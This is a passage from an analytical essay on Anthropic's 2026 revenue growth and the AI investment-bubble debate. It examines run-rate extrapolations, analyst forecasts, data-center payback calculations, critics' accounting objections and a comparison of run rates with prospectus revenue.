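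Anthropic's revenue was growing by a factor of 10 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 12, and OpenAI's by a factor of 3.4. At those rates, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with an interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The intervals reflected only the noise in the data, and Epoch AI called the method "aggressive" because such fast growth often slows as companies get larger. It had found weak signs of a slowdown, with Anthropic growing sevenfold a year since July 2025. On that trend, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in December.

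Anthropic passed OpenAI in April, when its run rate rose above $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025. At sevenfold annual growth, it would have reached about $28 billion by the end of July, or about $34 billion at tenfold. The reported figure was $65 billion, far above an extrapolation that its makers considered aggressive.

Anthropic's growth could partly reflect business taken from OpenAI, in which case it would be weak evidence about the boom as a whole. *An update on AI's most important number*, a follow-up for Epoch AI (You and Bye, 2026), therefore adds the two companies' revenue together.

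| Date | Combined run rate | Yearly growth factor until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1 |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

The totals are somewhat too high, because Anthropic counts customers' full payments on cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, the market was clearly growing, and at an increasing rate. You and Bye were unsure whether this would last. Coding agents might have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold the next year. Or each new ability might bring in a new group of customers. They noted that growth may already have slowed in 2026, since the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

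Some cruder extrapolations of Anthropic's growth have already failed. The Atlantic calculated in the spring that Anthropic would be taking in more money than any other company in the world by early 2027 if its growth rate held. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third.

### The case that investors and analysts made

Axios reported that, at the February funding round, Anthropic attributed its growth to businesses being willing to pay more for AI than consumers. Investors who put in $30 billion evidently accepted this explanation, and they gain if later buyers accept it too. Demand for the shares continued to grow. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described "rabid" competition for existing shares around the time of the May round, which raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

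When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, the brokerage Needham started coverage with a buy rating and a price target of $150. Its analyst, Scott Berg, argued that businesses were rushing to adopt coding agents. *Wall Street calls Anthropic 'a steal' and 'generational opportunity'* (Chittum, 2026) reported that he called the shares "a steal" after they fell below $83. Wedbush, with a target of $120, emphasized that AI had yet to reach much of the world's office work. 钛媒体's *Melius给予Anthropic"买入"评级，目标价155美元* reported that Melius set a target of $155 because it expected users to consume more tokens while the cost of each task fell.

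Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*, pointed out that the first analysts to publish ratings worked for firms that were outside the deal and so had earned no fees from selling the shares. These firms still had some financial interest, since brokerages make money when clients trade and often hope to work on a company's later deals. By 1 December at least a dozen analysts rated the stock a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (MarketWatch, 2026). Analysts rarely issue sell ratings on any company, so this near-unanimity is less significant than it seems.

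Their revenue forecasts are more informative. Goldman Sachs expected about $52 billion in 2026 and $136 billion in 2027. Citizens expected $52.5 billion and $137 billion, according to 金融界's *Citizens Bank首次覆盖Anthropic 给予跑赢大盘评级及125美元目标价* (2026), and Needham forecast revenue growth of 156% in 2027. Forecasts this close probably rely on much the same information, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

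Goldman's figures also imply that revenue growth will slow in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then pick up again. Subtracting revenue for the first nine months from its 2026 forecast leaves about $19 billion for the fourth quarter, only 11% more than the third. To reach $136 billion in 2027, revenue would then have to grow by about 25% every quarter. Goldman may simply have been cautious about the fourth quarter.

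### What would have to be true

This view is right only if customers keep buying after measuring what they get for their money, sales exceed the full cost of the compute behind them, and the shortage lasts until the data centers now under construction open. Kedrosky compared the situation to American housing in 2006, when strong demand led builders to put up more homes than people could afford.

Revenue also has to catch up with spending across the industry. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone planned up to $520 billion of capital spending for 2026. You and Bye cited an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. Data centers last for several years and serve other purposes, so the two figures needn't match in any one year. But if the companies keep spending at that rate, AI revenue will have to grow several times over, and much of the growth will have to come from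 customers who aren't writing software.

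## The view that the revenue is real but the investment and prices are too high

People who hold this view accept that Anthropic's customers are paying and that its sales have grown at record speed. They doubt that profits will ever repay what companies are spending on data centers and what investors are paying for shares. A bubble in this sense means that prices are too high relative to eventual profits, which can be true even when sales are growing fast.

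In 2025, Quartz quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI and that it was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. The economist Jared Bernstein told Connecticut Public (2025) that the question was whether the expected returns justified the amount of financing. He noted that the railroads ruined many investors before they transformed economies.

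### How investors can lose money on a growing company

Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion. Investors expect revenue to double every year for three years, to $80 billion. They expect the company to be worth five times its revenue by then, or $400 billion, so they buy it for $250 billion. If revenue grows by 50% a year instead, it reaches about $34 billion. Revenue has more than tripled, but at five times revenue the company is worth about $169 billion, and the investors have lost almost a third of their money.

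Growth rates usually fall as companies get larger, because the same percentage increase requires more new spending from customers each time. Anthropic's ninefold growth in 2025 added about $8 billion to its run rate. Another ninefold rise from the $65 billion it reached this summer would add $520 billion. That is more than half of the $800 billion to $1 trillion the global software industry earns in a year, according to *How much!?!?* (2026), the Australian fund manager Montgomery Investment Management's survey of estimates of the revenue AI needs.

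Just before Anthropic's shares began trading, Harvard Business School professor David Yoffie told the Washington Post that "no company in history has grown so big, so fast" and that expectations for further rapid growth "will be off the charts" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). Yoffie did not call the shares overpriced in these remarks, but a price that depends on such expectations can fall while sales are still rising quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already slowed from 144% to 47%, though growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

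The usual test for an overpriced share compares its price with the company's earnings, and by that test technology shares had become cheaper by late March 2026. Rogelberg's *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026) cites John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, who said the sector's price-earnings ratio had been falling since about October 2025 and was at its lowest since the pandemic. But he suspected that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves".

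Higgins's idea matters most for chipmakers, whose earnings come from other companies' spending on data centers. If that spending falls, so do the earnings, and shares that looked cheap turn out to have been expensive. In November the market strategist Ed Yardeni argued that prices showed none of the irrational exuberance of 1999, since chipmakers had lower price-earnings ratios than the market as a whole, according to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026). That is a good answer to the charge that investors are paying too much for today's profits, but it doesn't address Higgins's doubt that the profits will last.

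Overpricing could also be limited to a few companies. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India's AI Summit* placed the risk with OpenAI rather than with AI in general.

### A useful technology with poor returns for its builders

In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, published in April 2026, Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that AI could succeed while the companies building its data centers do badly. He argues that no large cloud company can risk falling behind its rivals, so each has good reason to keep buying chips. When they all do so, capacity grows and prices fall, which benefits customers but leaves shareholders with a poor return. He compares this to the telecom companies that laid too much fiber in the late 1990s.

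Brightman's argument depends heavily on how quickly chips lose their earning power. The cloud companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. He estimated a chip's yearly revenue from its hourly rent, assuming that customers rent it 60% of the time. It brings in about $15,800 a year at $3 an hour and about $5,300 at $1. He then subtracted depreciation, running costs and an 8% annual charge for the capital tied up. By the fourth year, the chip no longer covered its full cost, though it still earned enough to be worth running.

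If chips earn a proper return for only three years, their owners have to replace about a third of them every year to keep the same capacity. Brightman calculated that, on this assumption, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion of investment then forecast for 2026 would add to the cloud companies' stock of equipment. The rest would replace equipment that had lost its value.

The rents Brightman used are open to question. He reports that the hourly rate for Nvidia's H100 chip fell from nearly $8 in 2024 to less than $1 in early 2026, but the 2026 figure comes from the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice. In December 2025 the large providers were still charging $2 to $3. The Atlantic, by contrast, reported that a 2022 Nvidia chip, apparently the same one, cost more in spring 2026 than three years earlier. Brightman concedes that spot prices can overshoot in both directions.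 A three-year life is possible, but the evidence for it is weak so far.

### Spending ahead of revenue

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 2021 to 2025 and now teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became more pessimistic during 2026. Shortly before Bloomberg's March report, he told an investment conference that companies would spend $500 billion to $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year, whereas generative AI had earned about $50 billion in 2025. *The Fed, AI, and economic uncertainty* (Mayor, 2026) reports that he saw "more downside risk than upside potential" but left open whether this was a boom or a bubble. Peter Fisher, a former head of bond investing at BlackRock, said at the same event that fixed costs were so high that investors had to worry about getting their money back.

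In May, Gensler's *On AI in Finance* (2026) put spending at $700 billion to $800 billion and revenue at a tenth to an eighth of that. At that point he treated the bubble as an open question, but on 16 November he told CNN, "It's already a bubble." Wilkins's *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"* (2026) quotes him more fully, saying that new technologies reach a point where investment "plateaus, it retrenches", and that he expected this to start before the 2028 presidential election. 财联社 reported that he expected a recession like the one after the dot-com crash and milder than that of 2008.

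He became more certain even though the gap between spending and revenue had narrowed. In 2025, by his figures, spending was about eight times revenue. By August 2026, the four largest builders' planned capital spending for the year was about seven times the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Debt seems to have worried him more than this gap. In November he said that lenders had lent too much too quickly, and that circular financing (suppliers investing in their own customers) and off-balance-sheet deals were hiding their exposure. He thought the first to fail would be smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them to AI developers.

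The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz pointed to the same gap two weeks after Bloomberg's report. He calculated that the big cloud companies were spending $12 on AI infrastructure for every $1 they earned from AI, and that this revenue would have to grow about fivefold within five years to justify the spending (Tunguz, 2026). That growth looks more achievable now than it did in March, since Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate grew three and a half times between January and August. But the revenue needed has also increased, because planned spending has risen well above the $575 billion he used.

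Rapid growth at Anthropic may also encourage companies to build more AI infrastructure. Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, has pointed out that demand for this infrastructure comes increasingly from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If either one cut its spending, chipmakers, data center operators and their lenders would suffer.

### How much revenue would repay the investment

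A ratio of one year's spending to one year's revenue is a crude measure, because a data center earns money for years. A payback calculation instead asks how much revenue the equipment must bring in each year of its life to return the original outlay plus a profit:

yearly revenue needed = (outlay ÷ margin) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here *r* is the yearly return investors want, *n* is the life of the equipment in years, and the margin is the share of revenue left after running costs such as power and staff. The part containing *r* and *n* is the mortgage payment formula, which gives the equal yearly payment that repays a loan with interest over *n* years.

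Montgomery Investment Management sets out a common set of assumptions: assets that last eight years, a return of 12% and a margin of 40%. Under these assumptions, the $5.3 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to invest between 2025 and 2030 would require about $2.7 trillion of extra revenue a year.

The same four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 alone (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). At the midpoint of $730 billion, the yearly payment is about $147 billion. Covering that payment at the 40% margin would take $367 billion of revenue a year for eight years.

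| Assumptions for the $730 billion | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Eight years, 12% return, 40% margin | $367 billion |
| Same, but with an 8% return | $318 billion |
| Same, but with a 60% margin | $245 billion |
| 12% return and 40% margin, with servers lasting three years and buildings twenty | $579 billion |

The last row splits the outlay as Google split its own in the third quarter, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centers seven to 40 years. Assuming six years for the servers and 20 for the buildings gives $374 billion, so eight years is a reasonable average. Brightman's assumption of a three-year life raises the requirement by more than half.

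You and Bye cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On the central assumptions, 2026's spending alone requires nearly twice that in yearly revenue, and the market also has to pay for equipment from earlier years. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would require another $503 billion of revenue a year. If they instead spent $730 billion every year, the revenue needed would level off at about $2.9 trillion a year once eight years of equipment were in use. The consulting firm Bain uses a rule that a healthy cloud business spends about a quarter of its revenue on equipment, which gives almost the same total. According to Montgomery's survey, Bain's own projection assumed $500 billion of spending a year and so required $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030.

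The calculation overstates what AI products must earn, because some of the $730 billion isn't for AI. Amazon's total includes spending on its warehouses. AI can also pay for itself by improving advertising or search, and those gains aren't counted as AI revenue. On the other hand, the figure covers only the four largest builders. And when a customer pays Anthropic, only the part that Anthropic passes on to its cloud suppliers helps cover the cost of their data centers.

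Morgan Stanley's more favorable model, also in Montgomery's survey, puts the cloud companies' yearly returns at 25% to 50%. The bank assumes that a new Nvidia chip rents for $8.50 an hour and is in use 75% of the time, or that its owner sells tokens at $1.75 per million. Montgomery warns that the returns would quickly disappear if tokens fell below $1 per million or use dropped below 70%. Morgan Stanley and Brightman therefore disagree mainly about future prices, which depend on how much capacity rivals build and how much customers want.

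### Early spending, resale and delay

Builders pay for a data center before it earns any revenue, so spending runs ahead of revenue in every construction boom, including successful ones. Gensler accepts this. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that spreading the investment over 25 years might be "more convenient", but that the opportunity was available now and "we can fund this plan". He expected Amazon's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

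In May Gensler also gave the optimists' reply that companies were paying for the data centers largely with money from the stock market. When shareholders lose money, the damage usually spreads less than when borrowers default. That argument had weakened by the autumn. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Condon (2026) reported in *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* that borrowing had also become more expensive. Shares in CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies Gensler worries about, fell 15.5% on 14 October because investors feared it could not borrow cheaply enough to keep growing.

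A company with too much capacity can rent it out, as Elon Musk did when he supplied Anthropic. This protects a single builder that has overestimated its own needs. It works much less well if demand falls short across the industry, because many owners would be looking for tenants at once and rents would fall.

Companies also have limited room to delay spending. They can postpone chips they have not yet ordered, but chips already installed become outdated even if unused. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and about 70% of Anthropic's compute contracts by value cannot be cancelled, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because its suppliers were late.

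### What would prove this view wrong

Brightman says the spending will pay off only if four conditions all hold: demand grows faster than chips become obsolete, prices cover the full cost of computing, power shortages ease, and competition becomes less intense. Requiring all four seems too strict, because a shortage of power limits how much capacity rivals can add, which should keep rents up for anyone who already has a working data center.

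Rents for older chips are a more direct test. If chips bought in 2023 and 2024 still cover their full cost in their fourth and fifth years, Brightman's three-year life is wrong and the revenue needed is closer to $370 billion than $580 billion. The builders' cash flow is another test, since it should recover as sales catch up, even if they keep investing heavily. If it recovers only because they have stopped building, that would look more like the retrenchment Gensler predicts.

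Gensler's forecast also has a deadline of November 2028. If AI investment is still growing then and revenue has risen enough to pay for it, he will have been wrong about the timing and probably about the bubble. An earlier fall in share prices would not by itself prove him right, since shares can fall for many reasons and later recover.

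## The view that the revenue figures flatter the business

The most persistent critic of Anthropic's run rate is Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and regards the whole AI industry as a bubble. OpenAI, which has different motives, made one of the same criticisms in April 2026. The complaints are that Anthropic annualizes its best months, counts money its cloud partners keep, earns some of its revenue from its own investors, and sells Claude for less than it costs to run.

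### Multiplying the best month

Some critics dislike annualized revenue as a measure. In *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers wrote in April that the AI companies' habit of annualizing was "getting old" and was not quite what investors needed. The technology analyst Benedict Evans also disliked it, and in a newsletter that month he converted Anthropic's $30 billion back into monthly revenue of close to $2.5 billion (Evans, 2026). Neither accused the company of deceiving anyone, but Zitron, in *The Beginning Of History*, published on 10 March, called annualized revenue "a deliberate attempt to obfuscate things".

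Anthropic's formula is reasonable, since it multiplies 28 days of revenue by 13, which covers 364 days. Zitron believed the company multiplied four weeks of revenue by 12, which would understate a year. The timing of the figures is easier to criticize, because Anthropic published them alongside funding rounds and large deals, and as a private company it could stay silent after a bad month. This does little harm while sales keep rising, because later months soon pass each record, but it would mislead readers after a one-off spike.

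Quarterly accounts can show whether February was a peak. A run rate of $19 billion is $4.75 billion a quarter, so revenue below that in a later quarter would show that it was.

Zitron also suggested in May that Anthropic might be booking prepayments early, though he presented this as a guess. In his example, a customer pays $50 million for a year's tokens. If the customer uses them steadily, Anthropic should record about $4 million a month. If it recorded the whole payment at once, the payment would add $650 million to its run rate under its formula. Audited accounts would show prepaid but undelivered service as a liability, and an auditor would correct revenue booked too soon.

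### The finance chief's $5 billion

The most serious accusation drew on a court filing. On 9 March, Anthropic sued the government over its treatment in the Pentagon dispute, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, filed a sworn declaration. In the declaration, quoted in the Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court; CFO Krishna Rao says*, Rao wrote that Anthropic had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date", had spent over $10 billion on training and running its models, and had raised more than $60 billion from investors.

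Zitron thought this total was far too low to fit the run rates. He divided each run rate reported since January 2025 by twelve, estimated revenue for periods the reports missed, and arrived at $6.66 billion. He concluded that Anthropic could not have made the $4.5 billion the press had reported for 2025, and that either its run rates were wrong or it calculated them in an unusual way. The flyingpenguin blog post *Where's Ed* compared the run rate to a speedometer and total revenue to an odometer, and put the overstatement at 25% to 35%. It suggested that "annualized" might mean the best week times 52.

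Both arguments assume that Rao's total ran up to the day he filed it. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters Breakingviews that the total covered recognized revenue from 2023 to December 2025, according to the column as quoted in a Hacker News thread started by latinodev. That would leave out the two months in which the run rate doubled.

A fast-growing company can have a run rate far above everything it has ever earned. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, then:

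total revenue to date = current run rate ÷ ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly growth | Total revenue to date, as a share of the current run rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 247% |
| Twofold | 144% |
| Threefold | 91% |
| Tenfold | 43% |

If a company's run rate grows steadily tenfold a year, its lifetime revenue is $3.9 billion when the run rate reaches $9 billion and $8.3 billion when it reaches $19 billion. Anthropic's actual total at the end of 2025 was higher than $3.9 billion because its run rate grew fastest early in the year. The run rate had reached $5 billion by the end of July, compared with less than $4 billion under steady growth.

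Zitron's sum also comes closer to the reported 2025 revenue than he thought, once the weeks it leaves out are added. In flyingpenguin's tabulation, the sum uses eight one-month figures for 2025. Zitron's estimates for the gaps add 79 days, for a total of about 322 days. The missing six weeks fall around September, when the run rate was between $5 billion and $7 billion, so revenue in those weeks was roughly $600 million to $800 million. Adding that to his $3.64 billion for the year gives $4.2 billion to $4.5 billion. The prospectus later put 2025 revenue at about $4.6 billion.

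Revenue from earlier years was small. Futurum Group gives a run rate of $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion that December, which implies a little under $400 million for the year. The total by the end of 2025 was therefore about $5 billion, as the Breakingviews source said. If so, Rao's "to date" was careless, because most readers would take it to mean 9 March, when the run rates imply a total of more than $7 billion.

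Critics also argued that Rao would have used the largest revenue figure he could, to impress the court with Anthropic's size. But a modest figure was enough for his purpose. He was arguing that Anthropic could not yet pay for its own computing and so depended on investors' confidence, which the government was damaging.

The dispute resumed in May, when the Wall Street Journal reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion. Zitron wrote in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that if both this figure and Rao's were correct, Anthropic had made over 90% of its lifetime revenue in a single quarter. But Rao's declaration came three weeks before the quarter ended, so it could not have included the revenue from those weeks, which was about $1.8 billion by Zitron's own estimate for March.

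### Counting the cloud companies' share

On 12 April, six days after Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent her staff a memo arguing that Anthropic's accounting for its revenue-sharing deals with Amazon and Google had "inflated" the figure by roughly $8 billion. This is according to *OpenAI says Microsoft limited its reach, slams Anthropic for inflated 30B revenue*, which cites CNBC's account of the memo. Nusca (2026) covered the memo for Fortune two days later in *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections*.

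OpenAI had an obvious interest in the claim. Its own run rate was about $25 billion, so taking $8 billion off Anthropic's would have put OpenAI back ahead while both companies were preparing to sell shares. Dresser also said OpenAI's figures were closer to what it "would be held to as a public company". Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* expressed some doubt, and noted that private companies' methods are so opaque that their revenue figures are easy to attack.

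Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through cloud partners differently. People familiar with the arrangements told Semafor that when a partner sells $1 of tokens, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, about 20 cents. American accounting rules allow either method, depending on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic treats itself as the provider and the cloud companies as distributors, and records their share as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the provider.

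The choice affects more than revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a platform that keeps $30, and running the model costs $40.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 43% |
| Platform's share, recorded as a sales cost | $30 | none |
| Profit before other costs | $30 | $30 |

Gross reporting makes the company look larger and its gross margin look better, but dollar profit is the same. It can also exaggerate growth if more sales move to cloud platforms, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. If the platforms kept 30%, that shift would have overstated the year's growth factor by about 5%, which is small compared with a rise of several hundred percent.

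Dresser's $8 billion figure is harder to support. Semafor also reported a discrepancy of up to $8 billion, but that was the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate by reporting gross. If OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar of sales through partners, those sales come to about $10 billion, of which it was counting $2 billion. The two figures may share an origin, but the amount OpenAI would add to its revenue does not show how much to subtract from Anthropic's.

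Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, about $14 billion of the $30 billion, came through cloud platforms. Net reporting would remove $8 billion only if the platforms kept about 55% of what customers paid through them. Anthropic's accounts will show the size of this adjustment if they list payments to cloud partners separately.

### Investors as customers

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also sell Claude to their customers, and Microsoft and Nvidia are investors too. This raises the suspicion that some of Anthropic's revenue is its investors' money coming back to it. Gensler warned about circular financing in the industry as a whole. Futurum Group discussed Anthropic more specifically, but it treated the overlap between investors and suppliers as a governance and conflict-of-interest issue and did not claim that the revenue was false.

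The usual circular deal would not raise Anthropic's revenue. If Amazon invests $1 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's servers, Amazon's sales rise. Anthropic records the investment as capital, because money from selling shares is not revenue, and the server spending as a cost. Anthropic's sales would rise only if an investor bought Claude for its own use, as Microsoft does for Copilot Cowork, or paid for use that no outside customer wanted.

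To test this charge, investors would need to know how much Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia spend on Claude for their own use. That figure should exclude sales they pass on from outside customers, because the money comes from those customers. Companies normally disclose significant dealings with related parties in their accounts, but a buyer with a small stake may not count as a related party.

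### Selling below cost

Even correctly counted revenue from outside customers may be a poor measure of demand if the seller loses money on each sale. Zitron has made this argument repeatedly, most fully about Claude subscriptions. In *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, published on 17 March, he wrote that a subscriber paying $20 a month could use as much as $163 of tokens at Anthropic's list prices. Applying a reported gross margin of 38%, he estimated that providing those tokens would cost Anthropic $101. He wrote that someone on the $200 plan could use more than $2,700 of tokens, and called the companies "dramatically, horrendously unprofitable on subscriptions".

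These are limits for the heaviest users, and Zitron acknowledges that not everyone reaches them. Anthropic's documentation put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, which he dismissed as unrealistic for anyone writing code. Over 21 working days, that is $126 of tokens, which would cost Anthropic about $78 to produce at the same margin. At that level, Anthropic would lose money on a $20 plan but make money on the $100 and $200 plans. The $78 may be too high. If subscriptions lose as much as Zitron believes, Anthropic's margin on metered sales must be above the 38% average, so the tokens cost less to produce than he assumes.

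Zitron's other evidence covers the whole company. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reported from unnamed sources that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. Rao's declaration, which gives over $10 billion of computing costs and over $5 billion of revenue, also suggests that Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned. But both cost figures seem to combine training with inference. A company can profit on every token it sells and still lose money because it is training its next model.

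Zitron rejects this distinction. He argues that an AI company must keep training new models to stay in business, so training is as much a cost of its product as inference is. That is a reasonable way to judge whether Anthropic can survive, but it is less useful for judging whether customers pay an artificially low price, because training costs do not rise with each additional sale.

Zitron was also suspicious of the forecast, leaked in May, that Anthropic would make an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a lower fee in May and June as the service started up. A reduction of about 22% over those two months would equal the entire forecast profit. Zitron thought the companies had arranged the discount to make that quarter look more profitable. But the lower fee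 would be ordinary if Anthropic paid less because it received less computing.

Accounts that separate inference from training would show whether Anthropic covers the cost of serving its customers. Testing Zitron's main claim would also require separating subscriptions from metered use. Subscriptions brought in only about a fifth of revenue in the first half of 2026, so even if Anthropic subsidized them heavily, most of its sales would be unaffected unless it also underpriced tokens.

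Accounts are less useful for judging how many subscribers would stay if the subsidy ended. Zitron thinks prices would have to rise by at least 300%, taking the $20 plan to at least $80, and that most consumers would leave. He calculated that a company with 100 engineers on $200 monthly plans would see its yearly bill rise from $240,000 to $912,500 if it switched to metered tokens and each engineer used $25 worth a day. That assumes the engineers work every day of the year; over 250 working days, the bill would be $625,000.

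## Does the run rate match the revenue later reported?

Until Anthropic filed its prospectus in the autumn of 2026, outsiders could check its run rates only against leaks and a court declaration. The first version, filed on 26 October, had accounts up to June, and the company added the third quarter a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, against $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Auditors have not checked these interim figures, but they are much more reliable than a run rate in a press release, because a company that misstates revenue in a prospectus is liable to the investors who relied on it.

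### Anthropic's formula

Anthropic also published its method for calculating the run rate. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, describes it from the second amendment, filed on 10 November:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (one month's subscription fees)

A person familiar with the matter gave Reuters Breakingviews the same formula in May, and Willison quoted it. Anthropic therefore seems not to have switched to a more flattering method before selling its shares.

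If usage brought in 80% of the $19 billion run rate, as it did of revenue over the first half of the year, customers would have paid about $1.17 billion in usage fees over 28 days. Multiplied by 13, that is $15.2 billion. The remaining $3.8 billion would come from $317 million in monthly subscriptions, multiplied by 12. Usage will probably continue to make up most of the run rate, because Anthropic expects it to bring in the vast majority of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026).

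A 28-day period has an advantage over a calendar month because it always contains four of each weekday. Calendar months can have 20 to 23 working days, which matters for a product people use mostly at work.

The short period also makes the result sensitive to unusual weeks, because every extra dollar of usage adds $13 to the run rate. Anthropic warns that holidays can move the figure. If the $9 billion for the end of 2025 was measured on the last day of the year, it covered 4 to 31 December. Office closures over Christmas would have lowered it, and some of January's jump would have been a return to normal. But many developers spent the holiday trying out coding agents, so the holiday could have raised or lowered the figure overall.

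Anthropic also cautions that it calculates the run rate from internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, and that the figure is not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate can include payments from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. These customers supplied an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The same share of the $19 billion run rate would be about $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Anthropic also counted these payments in its reported revenue, so they do not create a gap between the two measures, but part of the run rate came from customers Anthropic might later cut off.

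### Run rates and revenue side by side

Most of the run rates below come from Anthropic's announcements, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) and Willison (2026) have collected. The exceptions are the $19 billion, which came from Bloomberg's sources and Amodei's remarks to investors; the $65 billion, which came from press reports; and the figure for 30 September, which Ehsan calculated. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter, and revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's $4.59 billion minus the first nine months.

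| Period | Revenue | Scaled up to a year | Run rates reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion | About $1 billion at the start of January, $1.4 billion in March |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | $5 billion by the end of July |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion | About $9 billion at the end of December |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion at the end of February |
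| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | Over $30 billion on 6 April, over $47 billion in May |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | Over $65 billion in July, about $71 billion on 30 September |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Not yet reported | | About $81 billion on 31 October |

If sales are rising, a quarter's revenue scaled up to a year should fall between the run rates at the start and end of the quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, the scaled-up revenue was $18.9 billion, and the run rate rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion. The later quarters also pass this test, but it is easy to pass when growth is so fast because the two run rates are far apart. A stricter test is to estimate each month's revenue from the run rate and compare the quarter's total with the revenue reported.

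### Rebuilding the first quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and $11.56 billion in the second quarter, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter. Axios gave the same first-quarter figure in August, citing Bloomberg. Multiplied by four, it comes to $18.9 billion, close to the run rate in the March headline.

This match is meaningful because the $19 billion run rate was based on February, the middle month of the quarter. January's lower sales and March's higher sales should roughly cancel out, though with compound growth March exceeds February by more than January falls short of it. If the run rate was right, the quarter's revenue should have been slightly more than $4.75 billion, a fourth of $19 billion.

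Revenue can be estimated month by month from the run rate. For a 31-day month, dividing the run rate at the end of the month by 12 gives a good estimate. February had 28 days, so its usage fees are the usage part of the run rate divided by 13.

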